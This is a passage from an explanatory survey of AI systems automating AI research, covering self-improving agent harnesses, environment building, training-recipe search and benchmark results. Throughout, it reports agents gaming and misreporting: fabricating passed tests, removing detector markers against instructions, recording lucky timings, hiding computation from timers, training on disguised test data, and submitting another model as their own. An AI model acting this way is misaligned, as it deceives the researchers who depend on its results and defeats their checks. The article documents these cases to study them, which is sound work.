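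The verifier improves the model by adding information the model lacks, but it also limits how far the model can improve. In a simplified mathematical setting, Yi and colleagues proved that repeated retraining moves the model towards what the verifier accepts as correct, so a biased verifier eventually passes on its bias, and early gains can stall or reverse. R-Zero's verifier is a vote among the Solver's own answers and adds no outside information, which may be why its label quality and scores declined. A program that runs code or computes an answer is a much better verifier, but only for material it can check.

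### Building practice environments for agents

Reinforcement learning environments provide that kind of outside check for agents. An environment for an office agent might contain a copy of a calendar app filled with invented meetings, a request to move one of them, and a grader that inspects the calendar afterward. If the app has no tool for moving meetings, the agent can't succeed. If the grader checks only that the old time slot is empty, the agent can get full marks by deleting the meeting.

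*LegoEnv* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to automate the construction of environments. The system assembles each one from reusable parts: the user's goal, the rules, the data and the application. When an environment is faulty, the system repairs the part responsible, which also fixes the other environments that use that part. It built 5,465 environments covering 223 applications, and one round of repairs raised the share that were solvable from 71.6% to 88.3%.

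Training on example solutions from these environments raised a Qwen model's score on AutomationBench, a separate test, from 16% to 32%. Reinforcement learning, where the automatically built graders supply the reward, raised a newer Qwen model's score from 37.6% to 40.3%. These results are stronger evidence that the environments yield useful examples than that the graders work. Bad graders are also harder to find than impossible tasks. If a strong agent fails an environment every time, the environment is probably faulty, but a grader that accepts a deleted meeting only raises the agent's score.

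AI can also adjust environments to the agent that is learning. An agent learns little from tasks that are too easy or so hard that it never succeeds. The system in *EnvHarness* (2026) modifies existing environments to suit each agent, which improved results on unseen tasks by up to 9 points. In *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), a language model redesigns its own training environment, though that environment is a simple grid world. Liu and colleagues caution that building individual environments is not enough, because agents need plentiful, varied and reliable experience.

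### What still waits for a training run

AI can already maintain much of the pipeline's code, write exercises that a program can grade, and build thousands of environments, although people still have good reason to check the graders. Choosing pretraining data is much less exposed to automation, because agents can propose filters far faster than anyone can test them properly.

Each 200-program search in *AutoData* took about 133 GPU-hours. The full-size test in *Data Darwinism Part II* needed far more compute. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a three-billion-parameter model needs about 9 × 10²¹ operations to learn from 500 billion tokens, or around 6,300 hours on an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed. Testing 200 filters that way would take about 1.3 million GPU-hours, and three billion parameters is small for a modern model.

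Stopping the runs early is risky. Mi and colleagues found that differences between cleaning methods often appeared only after hundreds of billions of tokens, and that the ranking could reverse along the way. Using their AI judge instead would take less compute, since it rated the cleaned documents without any training runs. A model trained on data cleaned with lower-rated instructions scored 2.93 points less than one trained on data cleaned with the top-rated instructions. This agrees with the judge's ratings, but it is a single comparison.

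## Can agents improve the harness they run in?

An agent can edit the harness it runs in because the prompts, tools, memory and logic for when to retry or stop are all ordinary code or text. The changes take effect on the next run, whereas a new training dataset has no effect until a model is trained on it.

Small details of a harness can matter a lot. Suppose a coding agent's only editing tool overwrites whole files. To fix one line of a 2,000-line file, the model has to write out all 2,000 lines, which uses many tokens and risks introducing errors in the other 1,999. A tool that swaps one piece of text for another takes about twenty lines of code and removes the problem.

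Writing a harness is a coding task, so several research teams have given coding agents their own source code to improve, without changing the model's weights. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), for example, describes an agent that solves programming tasks and edits its own code, in the hope that as it gets better at coding, it will also make better edits.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with coding tests. Their system starts with an archive containing one simple agent, which runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. Each round then works as follows:

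1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favoring agents with high scores and few children.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the log of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents go on to 200 in total.
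5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The chance of picking an agent as a parent is proportional to

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks it solved and n is its number of working children. An agent that solved 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. One that solved only 30% but has no children gets about 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to try the weaker agent.

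The first agent solved 20% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source Python projects. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gave themselves tools for viewing part of a file and replacing a single string. They also learned to make several attempts at a task and have another model choose the best one.

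Keeping weak agents in the archive was important. Two of the SWE-bench winner's ancestors scored worse than their parents. The system reached only 39.7% when it always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent, and 23% when it kept just the latest working version.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has also produced a clear case of reward hacking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes made up a tool call and its result when its context got very long. In one log it reported that six tests had passed, although it had not run any. Zhang, Hu and colleagues had the system try to fix this problem. The harness logged a special marker whenever the model used a tool. The scoring code searched the model's own text for those markers, which would appear there only if the model was imitating a tool call.

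Agent 114 got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two changes. It had removed the markers from the harness, against explicit instructions, so the detector had nothing to find. On score alone, it would have beaten agent 96, which made a real attempt at the problem and scored 1.67. The agents couldn't see the scoring code in this experiment, and cheating was more common when they could.

### AIDE² and its hidden tests

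Hidden scores have a larger role in AIDE², which the startup Weco AI announced in July 2026. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a program, such as the training script for a small model, by writing one version after another. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's code.

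The inner agent was a stripped-down version of AIDE, an earlier Weco agent, and ran on Gemini 3 Flash. The outer agent was the one Weco uses in production, which its engineers had developed over two years. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7.

Every version of the inner agent worked on the same tasks with the same dollar budget, so no version could win by spending more. Each task had a public score, which the agent saw while it worked, and a private score based on data it never saw. A rewrite replaced the current version only if it had a higher average private score. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current version on the public score, so using the private score probably kept out many changes that only looked like improvements.

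The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites over eight days, and the system kept seven. The average private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the production agent. Two more runs kept two and four rewrites. Because the system used those scores to choose the rewrites, results on four benchmarks from outside the run are more informative:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Production agent |
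|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming-contest optimization) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather-forecasting code) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent clearly beats the production agent on ALE-Bench, but the production agent is a weak baseline there because it did no better than the stripped-down agent. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, the final agent's lead is small enough to be chance. The weather result comes from one task with three runs per agent. The final agent found much the same fix in all three, while the production agent came close to it at most once.

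Two of the changes address familiar problems in agent design. The starting agent always built on its best solution so far and put its whole history into every prompt. The final agent switches among five strategies, from conservative edits to aggressive rewrites, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on its best solution. It also replaces the history with a short summary, which made prompts 7 to 50 times smaller by the end of a typical run, depending on the benchmark. Smaller prompts cost less, so the same budget can cover more attempts.

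Some of the new code does nothing. One rule meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution that scored well by luck never changed the agent's choice in any of the outside tests. Srikanth and colleagues say that it is unclear which parts of the final agent matter, and that its complexity could make it harder to put into production.

The team also measured reward hacking on GPU kernel tasks, which were not used to choose rewrites. Each agent made kernels faster in a stand-alone test, and the team then put the kernels into real training programs. A kernel counted as reward hacking if it was more than 2% faster alone but either lost over half of that speedup in training or crashed. The rate was 55% for the starting agent, 32% for the final one and 39% for the production agent.

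That is a fall from 21 to 12 of the 38 cases. The definition also counts legitimate kernels that work badly inside a full model, so some of the fall may come from better engineering rather than less cheating. Srikanth and colleagues don't know which rewrites caused the fall. One candidate is a new instruction reminding the model that a private test will determine its score.

### Improving an agent without scoring it

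A system that chooses agents by benchmark score can overfit to the benchmark, and it has to run every new agent on many tasks. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tests ELITE, a method that doesn't use benchmark scores. In each round, a model reads the current agent's code, proposes seven improvements and builds each one as a separate version of the agent. A script throws out any version that doesn't run. The model then reads the code of the remaining versions, works out which changes fit together, and writes one new agent that combines them. If the new agent fails a basic check of its tools and main program, the system keeps the old one.

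Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine. All three started from the same agent, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The two older systems chose agents by their scores on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of long software tasks, while ELITE had no access to those scores.

| | SWE-bench Pro (60 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Cost of the search |
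|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | $8 |

The starting agent probably had weaknesses that mattered especially on SWE-bench Pro. The two older systems gained more than 26 points on those tasks, which guided them, and almost nothing elsewhere. That looks like overfitting, but ELITE gained nearly as much on the same tasks without seeing any scores. The weaknesses were also easy to fix. In the first successful round of one run, six of the seven versions each raised the score from 60% to between 77% and 83%, while the seventh fell to 3%. The combined agent reached 81.7%, and all the later rounds together added only five points.

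In a single run, a variant that chose the highest-scoring version each round, instead of combining several, reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro but did worse than ELITE on the other two benchmarks. With a different model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, the older systems did gain six points on SWE-bench Verified, though ELITE gained more.

ELITE can work without scores only because its scripts catch broken agents. When Ren and colleagues removed these checks, the final agents averaged 59.4% on SWE-bench Pro, slightly below the starting agent, and lost more than 12 points on each of the other benchmarks.

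According to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), improvement slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything a fixed test can distinguish. The Red Queen Gödel Machine therefore keeps an evaluator but changes its criteria as the agents improve.

### What the testing costs

Testing can use many more tokens than the agent's assigned work. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) count the tokens an agent system uses to improve itself, which they call the RSI tax, separately from those it uses on its tasks. They evaluated six methods on 105 software-project tasks and 89 command-line tasks, using two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. The agents worked through the tasks in order, and each result counted before the agent could learn from it.

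Three of the methods search for improvements and test them on earlier tasks. Meta-Harness and RRSI search for better harness code, and EvoSkill for reusable skills. This testing accounted for 74.8% of the tax for Meta-Harness, 78.1% for EvoSkill and 93.6% for RRSI. In every combination of model and benchmark, all three methods spent more tokens on improving the agent than on the tasks.

A much simpler method, with no search or testing, matched or beat the accuracy of all three search methods in every combination and used 65.6% to 71.0% fewer tokens on average. After every four tasks, the model read about its recent failures and revised a note of at most 2,048 tokens, which the harness then included in later prompts.

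On the command-line tasks with DeepSeek, for example, an agent that never changed solved 69.7% and used 186 million tokens. An agent with notes solved 78.7% and used 215 million. Meta-Harness solved 77.5%, one task fewer than the agent with notes, and used 763 million tokens, of which 578 million were tax. Across the whole study, more than half of Meta-Harness's tax was spent on versions that no later task used.

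The study used short series of tasks. A company that runs the same harness millions of times could spread the cost of a search over all those runs, making the cost per run negligible. But that only helps if the search finds something better than the cheap method does, and in this study it didn't.

### Is the improved agent a better improver?

Most of these results show agents getting better at tasks. Recursive self-improvement also requires them to get better at making the next improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume that coding agents that get better at tasks also get better at improving themselves, because changing a harness is a coding task.

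The best evidence in the Darwin Gödel Machine paper comes from a version of the system in which the original agent makes every change. Its best agent reached 39% on SWE-bench, compared with 50% for the full system, and 28% on a Polyglot subset, compared with 38%. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with little variation, so luck is unlikely to explain the Polyglot gap. About 51% of the new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 33% when the original agent made the changes, apparently because better editing tools made self-editing more reliable.

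This skill seems to be narrow. *Hyperagents* (2026) tests it more directly by taking an agent from a finished run, keeping it fixed as the improver, and measuring how much it can improve other agents in a new domain over 50 rounds. Agents from the original Darwin Gödel Machine barely improved them, and neither did the agent they had started from. The paper's hyperagents did much better. A hyperagent is a single program that contains both the code for solving tasks and the code for making improvements, and it can edit both.

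Benchmark scores are also a poor guide to which agents will produce good successors. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) calls this the metaproductivity-performance mismatch, so its system judges an agent by how well the agent's descendants perform.

Weco's production agent proposed all 99 rewrites in the main AIDE² run, so the improver (I in Liu and colleagues' notation) never changed, while X changed seven times. Srikanth and colleagues then ran an "ignition test". They took the best inner agent from the first 50 steps and made it the outer agent, where it tried to improve a copy of itself. For comparison, the production agent tried to improve the same copy. Each had three runs of 50 steps.

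The average final scores were almost identical, 0.780 for the new agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The new one got close to its final level after about 20 steps instead of 40, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs too few to show that it makes improvements faster. More runs would have been too expensive.

Weco rates such results on a four-level scale, which 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 summarizes. At Level 0, AI can run the self-improvement loop, but human engineers make progress faster. At Level 1, self-improvement is more cost-effective than human engineering. Level 2 requires the improved agent to be better at making improvements, and Level 3 requires progress to keep speeding up on the same budget. Weco claims only Level 1 for AIDE².

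A harness can also improve the model inside it. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Tang, 2026) has a model search for good ways to divide a task among several copies of itself, then trains the model on the resulting work. After two cycles, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model performed 1.2 to 1.6 times as well per output token on four open-ended benchmarks. The same model proposes and judges these divisions, so a better model should improve the next search. Two cycles are not enough to tell whether the gains would continue, and each new cycle has to wait for training.

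### Do stronger models still need an elaborate harness?

Some parts of a harness only make up for a model's weaknesses. A model that never invents tool calls doesn't need code to detect them, so the next model may make much of the work on such parts worthless. Zhang, Hu and colleagues accept that better models have allowed simpler harnesses on current coding benchmarks. But they argue that a model can't absorb everything a harness does, because external memory, parallel attempts and separate checks of the model's work lie outside the model.

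The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports mixed results from running its harnesses with other models. The harness developed on Polyglot with o3-mini raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. But the harness developed on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score there from 19.0% to 59.5%. In the original harness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the newer model's improvement didn't show up in the scores because the harness was poor.

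Results with more recent models are also mixed. On ALE-Bench, with $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 in the final AIDE² harness, while Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model, scored 1,796 in the starting harness. On MLE-Bench, however, the better harness made no measurable difference to Fable 5. Ren and colleagues also tried ELITE on mini-swe-agent, an established and very simple harness, with Claude Opus 5.5. Its score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 71.7% to 83.3%, a gain of seven tasks out of 60, and it gained 8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6 on Polyglot.

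A strong model may also be able to build its harness as it works. The agent in *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) starts with little more than a command line and writes new tools while working on a problem. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it solved 45.8% of 731 SWE-bench Pro problems, compared with 43.6% for the same model in SWE-agent, which has hand-made tools. This suggests that strong models reduce the need for people to write harnesses, though the agent still needs tools.

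A better harness can make a task cheaper even when a strong model can already solve it without help. *SoL-Pi* (Han, 2026) reports that an automated search found four lasting improvements to Pi, a harness for coding agents. They change how the agent carries out actions, shortens its context, handles tool output and delegates reading. With GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the new harness performed about as well as the old one on 51 tasks while using 44.7% to 49.0% fewer tokens and costing about a third less.

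## Can AI find better training recipes?

An agent has to train a model to find out whether a change to a training recipe helped, whereas it can try out a change to its own harness within minutes.

Training repeats one step thousands of times. The model predicts the next token throughout a batch of text, a program calculates how wrong the predictions were (the loss), and the optimizer adjusts every weight to reduce that loss. The simplest optimizer uses the rule

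new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

where the gradient is how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. If the learning rate is too high, training becomes unstable, and if it is too low, training wastes compute. Practical optimizers also rescale the gradient before using it, and much of the research on recipes concerns how. The recipe also fixes how the learning rate changes during the run, how much text goes into each batch and what exactly the loss measures. For post-training it fixes the order and length of the stages. These usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and continue with reinforcement learning.

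### Telling a better recipe from a lucky run

Two runs of the same recipe end with different losses because each starts from different random weights. A number called the seed determines the random choices. Even two runs with the same seed differ slightly on GPUs, because GPU arithmetic is not perfectly repeatable.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, an AI company's report from August 2026, gives a sense of how large this noise is. Agents had to find a recipe that trains a 124-million-parameter model to a loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times on fixed seeds and get an average loss below 3.27859. The extra margin of 0.00141 keeps the chance of passing by luck to roughly one in a thousand. On a bell curve, that is 3.09 standard errors, so the rule assumes that single runs vary with a standard deviation σ of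 about 0.0013:

0.00141 = 3.09 × σ / √8

Suppose one recipe's true loss is 0.001 lower than another's. With this much noise, one run of each would rank them wrongly about 29% of the time. Eight runs of each would cut that to about 6%, but would take 16 training runs. If an agent tries 100 useless changes once each, the best will also typically look about 0.003 better than average by chance.

Some models exploit noise in the measurements. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a job in which the model finished speeding up some code, then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code. It recorded an unusually fast measurement as a new best, although it described the method in its notes as "same code, lucky measurement".

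### What Anthropic's 52-fold speedup measures

Anthropic repeatedly tests how much Claude can speed up code that trains a small model. In under a year, the average speedup rose from about 3x to about 52x. A skilled person achieves 4x. The system card lists intermediate results of 16.5x for Claude Opus 4.5 and 34x for Claude Opus 4.6.

Nearly all of the 52-fold speedup probably comes from more efficient code, not a better recipe. The score is a running time, and the new program must pass the same correctness checks as the old one, so it can improve its score by doing the same training with less wasted work. Prime Intellect notes that the test runs on a CPU node, where ordinary code can be very slow. Better recipes have produced much smaller gains. In Prime Intellect's task, which measures training steps rather than running time, the best human recipe needs 2,600 steps instead of 3,290, a 1.27-fold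 improvement. Even if Claude's solution included a recipe gain that large, faster code would still have to account for the remaining factor of 41.

Mythos Preview also used a new form of reward hacking on the test. It moved all the relevant computation into an existing function that ran outside the timed part of the program, so the timed part only had to look up the answer. Anthropic excluded the trials where its checks found such problems, and people reviewed the highest-scoring trials.

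### From the human speedrun to autoresearch

Prime Intellect took its task from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began with human contestants. They train a small GPT-2-style model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. Contestants had set 21 successive records by May 2025, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 3. The improvements ranged from new algorithms to code tuned for particular chips, so the faster times reflect gains in architecture and kernels as well as in the training recipe.

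AI agents were slow to catch up with humans. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 test in which the best agents recovered only 46% of the human speedup, even with hints. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), ten rounds of evolutionary search cut nanoGPT training time from the baseline's 35.9 minutes to 19.7. The same kind of search raised the score on a post-training task to 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. However, the models tended to run out of better ideas early. Training the idea-generating model on its experimental results improved its average idea but not its best, because it settled on simple proposals.

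In AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, an agent can change anything in a small language model's single training file, including the optimizer and the architecture, and tests each change in a five-minute run on one GPU. That freedom hasn't necessarily led to new methods. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled comparison in which the agent's edits behaved much like a search for better settings and performed worse than CMA-ES and TPE, two conventional search algorithms that don't use a language model.

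The company Recursive announced stronger results on June 11, 2026. Its *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that the company's system set new records in training a language model on a fixed budget, training a small model quickly, and optimizing GPU kernels. The system proposes an idea, implements it, runs and validates an experiment, and uses the result to choose the next one, pursuing many lines of research at once. The company describes the results as early. Like the human records, a record for training speed is ambiguous because it can come from either faster code or a better recipe.

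### Counting steps instead of minutes

Prime Intellect's version is a cleaner test of recipes, because faster code doesn't reduce the number of steps. The company did 153 runs across 18 models, and each run used eight H200 GPUs and lasted up to about eight days. The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't look up the human records.

| Model | Best after 24 hours | Best overall | Share of the human gain |
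|---|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | | 3,290 steps | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Human record | | 2,600 | 100% |

Small gaps in the table mean little. Two runs of the same model typically end up about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, which is more than the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 at that point. Prime Intellect also continued only the most promising run of each model, and Fable 5's run lasted three times as long as Opus 5's. But the spread from 8% to 82% is much too large to be noise.

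Nearly all the models found the same useful ideas, such as keeping the learning rate high for longer, limiting the size of weights and updates, and averaging the weights near the end of training. All of these resemble published methods, and no run produced a fundamentally new one. The better models stood out mainly by running better experiments. They repeated borderline tests with three random seeds, went back to rejected ideas after the recipe had changed, and removed parts that no longer helped. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of bugs in its implementation.

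The rules for records were strict because some models in earlier runs had abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test. Prime Intellect fixed the seeds and used a checker that the agents couldn't alter. A separate language model audited the runs every hour and found no cheating in hundreds of reports.

AI has done less well in other speedrun tests. Prime Intellect mentions one by the company Intology, in which agents with about 2.7 days on eight H100 GPUs recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. The difference from Fable 5's results is probably due partly to the models and partly to the time allowed, since Fable 5 made more than half of its gain after the first day.

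### Post-training on one GPU

Rank and colleagues tested agents on a more complete job. Each agent gets a base model with no post-training, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100 GPU. It has to find or make the data, write the training code and submit a trained model. Four base models and seven benchmarks make 28 combinations.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the weighted average from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' own post-trained versions of the models averaged 51.1%. Much of the agents' gain came from fixing simple failures, such as answers in the wrong format. Without further training, the base models averaged 18.1% when the prompt included a few examples.

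AI agents sometimes beat a model's developers at training it for a narrow task. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling (producing correct commands for software tools), while Google's own version scored 67%. Google used far more compute, but it was building a general assistant, while the agent had to prepare for only one test.

All the agents relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage, and Opus 4.6 did so in 3% of its tasks. The agents spent most of their time on the data and settings rather than the training method, often producing several versions of the same script.

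They also cheated in ways that aren't possible on a kernel benchmark. An AI judge flagged Opus 4.6 for contaminated training data in 12 of its 84 runs, mostly for training on material from the test. In one case it copied test problems and added a suffix to the function names, apparently to hide where the problems came from. Kimi K2.5 gave up on training in one run and submitted the developer's finished model as its own. Runs caught cheating received the base model's score, so they didn't raise the averages, but the judge may have missed some.

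Newer agents have closed part of the gap. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), Qwen3-4B, one of the four base models, averaged 36.5% when GPT-5.6 Sol trained it, compared with 27.5% when GPT-5.5 did and 44.8% for the developer's version. GPT-5.6 Sol's version again beat the developer's on function calling, 93.5% to 84.0%, but scored much lower on creative writing, 13.6% to 49.2%. A program can check function calls exactly, while the creative writing test relies on a model to grade the answers.

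Progress on this benchmark doesn't necessarily mean better recipes. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that raise scores mainly by organizing the agent's work or improving its search for data. RSI-Dojo itself generates many post-training tasks and records agents' attempts at them. A model can then train on those records and become better at training models, which would be a small case of recursive self-improvement.

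### Changing the settings or changing how a model learns

The seven benchmark scores don't show whether an improvement came from a new learning method, better data or a longer run. Chi and colleagues designed AI4AI-Bench to make that distinction. An agent gets the code of a real research project and four hours on one B300 GPU to improve its training algorithm. The agent can test ideas on a stand-in for the final score that takes little compute. A fresh machine then runs the submitted code for up to 12 hours, and an evaluator the agent never had access to scores the resulting model.

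There are ten projects, with measures as different as puzzle-solving and image quality, so Chi and colleagues convert every result to a common scale. The original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. For results better than the original, where a higher measure is better,

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (result − original) / (perfect − original)

In one project, the original algorithm produced a model that followed 42.4% of the test instructions correctly. Claude Opus 5's best version of the algorithm raised that to 62.2%, which scores about 0.41 on a scale where the original result is 0.1 and following every instruction correctly is 1.

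The 290 attempts averaged 0.166, and Opus 5 had the highest average of any model, 0.250. These averages understate how well the attempts did, because no recipe could make a small model perfect at programming or competition mathematics. The number of attempts that did worse than the original algorithm is more telling: 124, including some that produced no usable model.

A separate language model then classified what each submission had changed. Of the 263 submissions with a classifiable change, 141 kept the same learning method and adjusted settings such as training length, batch size or the number of trainable weights. The other 122 changed the loss, the update rule, the data or the kind of feedback the model learned from. Those 122 averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the 141 that kept the same method.

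That difference doesn't prove that changing the method improves results, because stronger models were also more likely to try it. One puzzle project also accounts for much of the gap. Without it, the averages are 0.182 and 0.128. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased the share of submissions that changed the learning method from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

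The best results came more from changing the task than from inventing an algorithm. The puzzle project's original code used reinforcement learning to train a model to play Sokoban, a box-pushing game, and the model solved 17% of test puzzles. The agents that reached 100% generated puzzles, labeled each step with the best move, and trained the model to imitate those moves. This was sensible, but it requires a way to compute the best move, which most tasks for language models lack.

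Another project removes 70% of a model's weights in a single pass. Opus 5 cut the pruned model's perplexity from 53.4 to about 13. One of the submissions at that level retrained the model after pruning, which the original code didn't do, so some of its gain came from using compute that the baseline didn't use. On the most ordinary task, supervised fine-tuning of a small coding model, only one of 29 configurations gained more than 0.1 percentage points, rising from 12.7% to 13.8%.

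### Why a recipe that wins on a small model can lose on a large one

Most of these experiments used models with at most a few billion parameters, and the speedrun's model has 124 million. Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that methods from its speedrun would scale or be used in real training.

Some gains are a fixed amount rather than a percentage. A trick that improves the start of training might save 500 steps. That is 17% of a 3,000-step run, but only 0.1% of a 500,000-step run if the saving stays at 500 steps.

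The best settings also change with model size. A learning rate that suits a small model is often too high for a large one, so a new optimizer may seem to fail at full size only because nobody has retuned it. Other problems appear late in training, so an aggressive recipe that does well in a 3,000-step speedrun may become unstable in a frontier run that lasts months.

Finally, some methods need a capable model to work at all. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that ideas using reinforcement learning or learning from examples in the prompt mostly failed on their small models, though they might work on stronger ones. A search at proxy scale would discard such ideas. Searching harder at that scale doesn't help, because an agent that picks the best of a thousand recipes for a small model also picks the one that best fits that model's peculiarities.

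Researchers can reduce the risk by testing a recipe at several sizes and extrapolating. Loss tends to fall with compute along a fairly smooth curve, called a scaling law:

loss = E + A / C^α

Here C is the compute used, E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, A is the removable loss at C = 1, and α is how quickly the removable loss shrinks as compute grows. Suppose two hypothetical recipes both have E = 2, with compute measured in multiples of the usual proxy run. The steady recipe has A = 1 and α = 0.10, and the late bloomer has A = 1.05 and α = 0.12.

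| Compute | Steady recipe | Late bloomer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.585 | 3.825 |
| 0.1 | 3.259 | 3.384 |
| 1 (the proxy run) | 3.000 | 3.050 |
| 10,000 (full size) | 2.398 | 2.348 |

The steady recipe wins the proxy test, so an ordinary search would keep it. At full size it loses, and it would need 3.9 times as much compute to match the late bloomer. But the steady recipe's lead already shrinks in the smaller runs, from 0.240 to 0.125 to 0.050 as compute grows. A fit to those three points predicts that the curves cross at about 11 times the proxy's compute. The two extra runs per recipe use only 11% as much compute as the proxy run.

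Such a prediction can easily go wrong over a 10,000-fold gap. If the estimated difference between the two values of α were off by 0.015, the late bloomer's advantage would disappear. An agent could cause such an error by tuning one recipe carefully at every size and the other at only one. The curve also can't predict an instability that begins only above the sizes tested. It works best for pretraining loss, since post-training benchmark scores are often less smooth.

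So the final evidence has to come from larger runs. Anthropic's system card gives this as one reason why higher productivity among its researchers doesn't translate directly into faster progress: promising ideas "need to be de-risked at scale", which takes compute. Agents can design these larger tests, start them and fit the curves. But a company that gets a hundred times as many recipe ideas from AI can't run a hundred times as many large tests, so it has to get better at choosing which ideas to test.

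### The weak-to-strong agents

The Anthropic experiment in which agents recovered 97% of a performance gap, against 23% for two researchers, is the best-documented attempt to move an AI-discovered training method into production. The agents were looking for a way to train a strong model on labels from a weaker one. Wen and colleagues scored each method by

gap recovered = (method − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

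If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong one reaches 80% when trained on correct answers, a method that gets the strong model to 75% has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 75% of the gap.

The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion, which kept every fine-tuning run under two hours. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days, mainly on predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, and shared their findings on a forum. Giving each agent a different starting direction sped up progress, because agents that chose their own soon settled on the same few ideas. The two researchers had spent their week tuning four methods from earlier papers, so the comparison is between inventing new methods and tuning existing ones.

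The 97% is also somewhat inflated. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some trained with many random seeds, kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next. Others worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when agents were allowed around ten in hundreds of hours.

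To see whether the methods worked on other tasks, the team tried two of them on mathematics and programming problems, retuning only the settings. The best method worked on both. The other relied on the strong model's guesses before training. It worked on mathematics but failed on programming, where those guesses were much worse.

The production test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's training infrastructure. The team chose a method that had recovered 78% of the gap, rather than the 97% method. It estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong by comparing it with the strong model's opinion, then trains on the corrected labels. The best version gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. On the production data, Sonnet 4's preferences between replies were too slight to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect this was because they had the model answer only "A" or "B" without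 reasoning first.

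## Can AI design better model architectures?

An agent usually has to train a model from scratch to test a new architecture, because weights learned in one architecture rarely work in another, whereas it can test a new post-training recipe on an existing model. Researchers began automating architecture design long before language models could write useful code.

### Choosing from a menu

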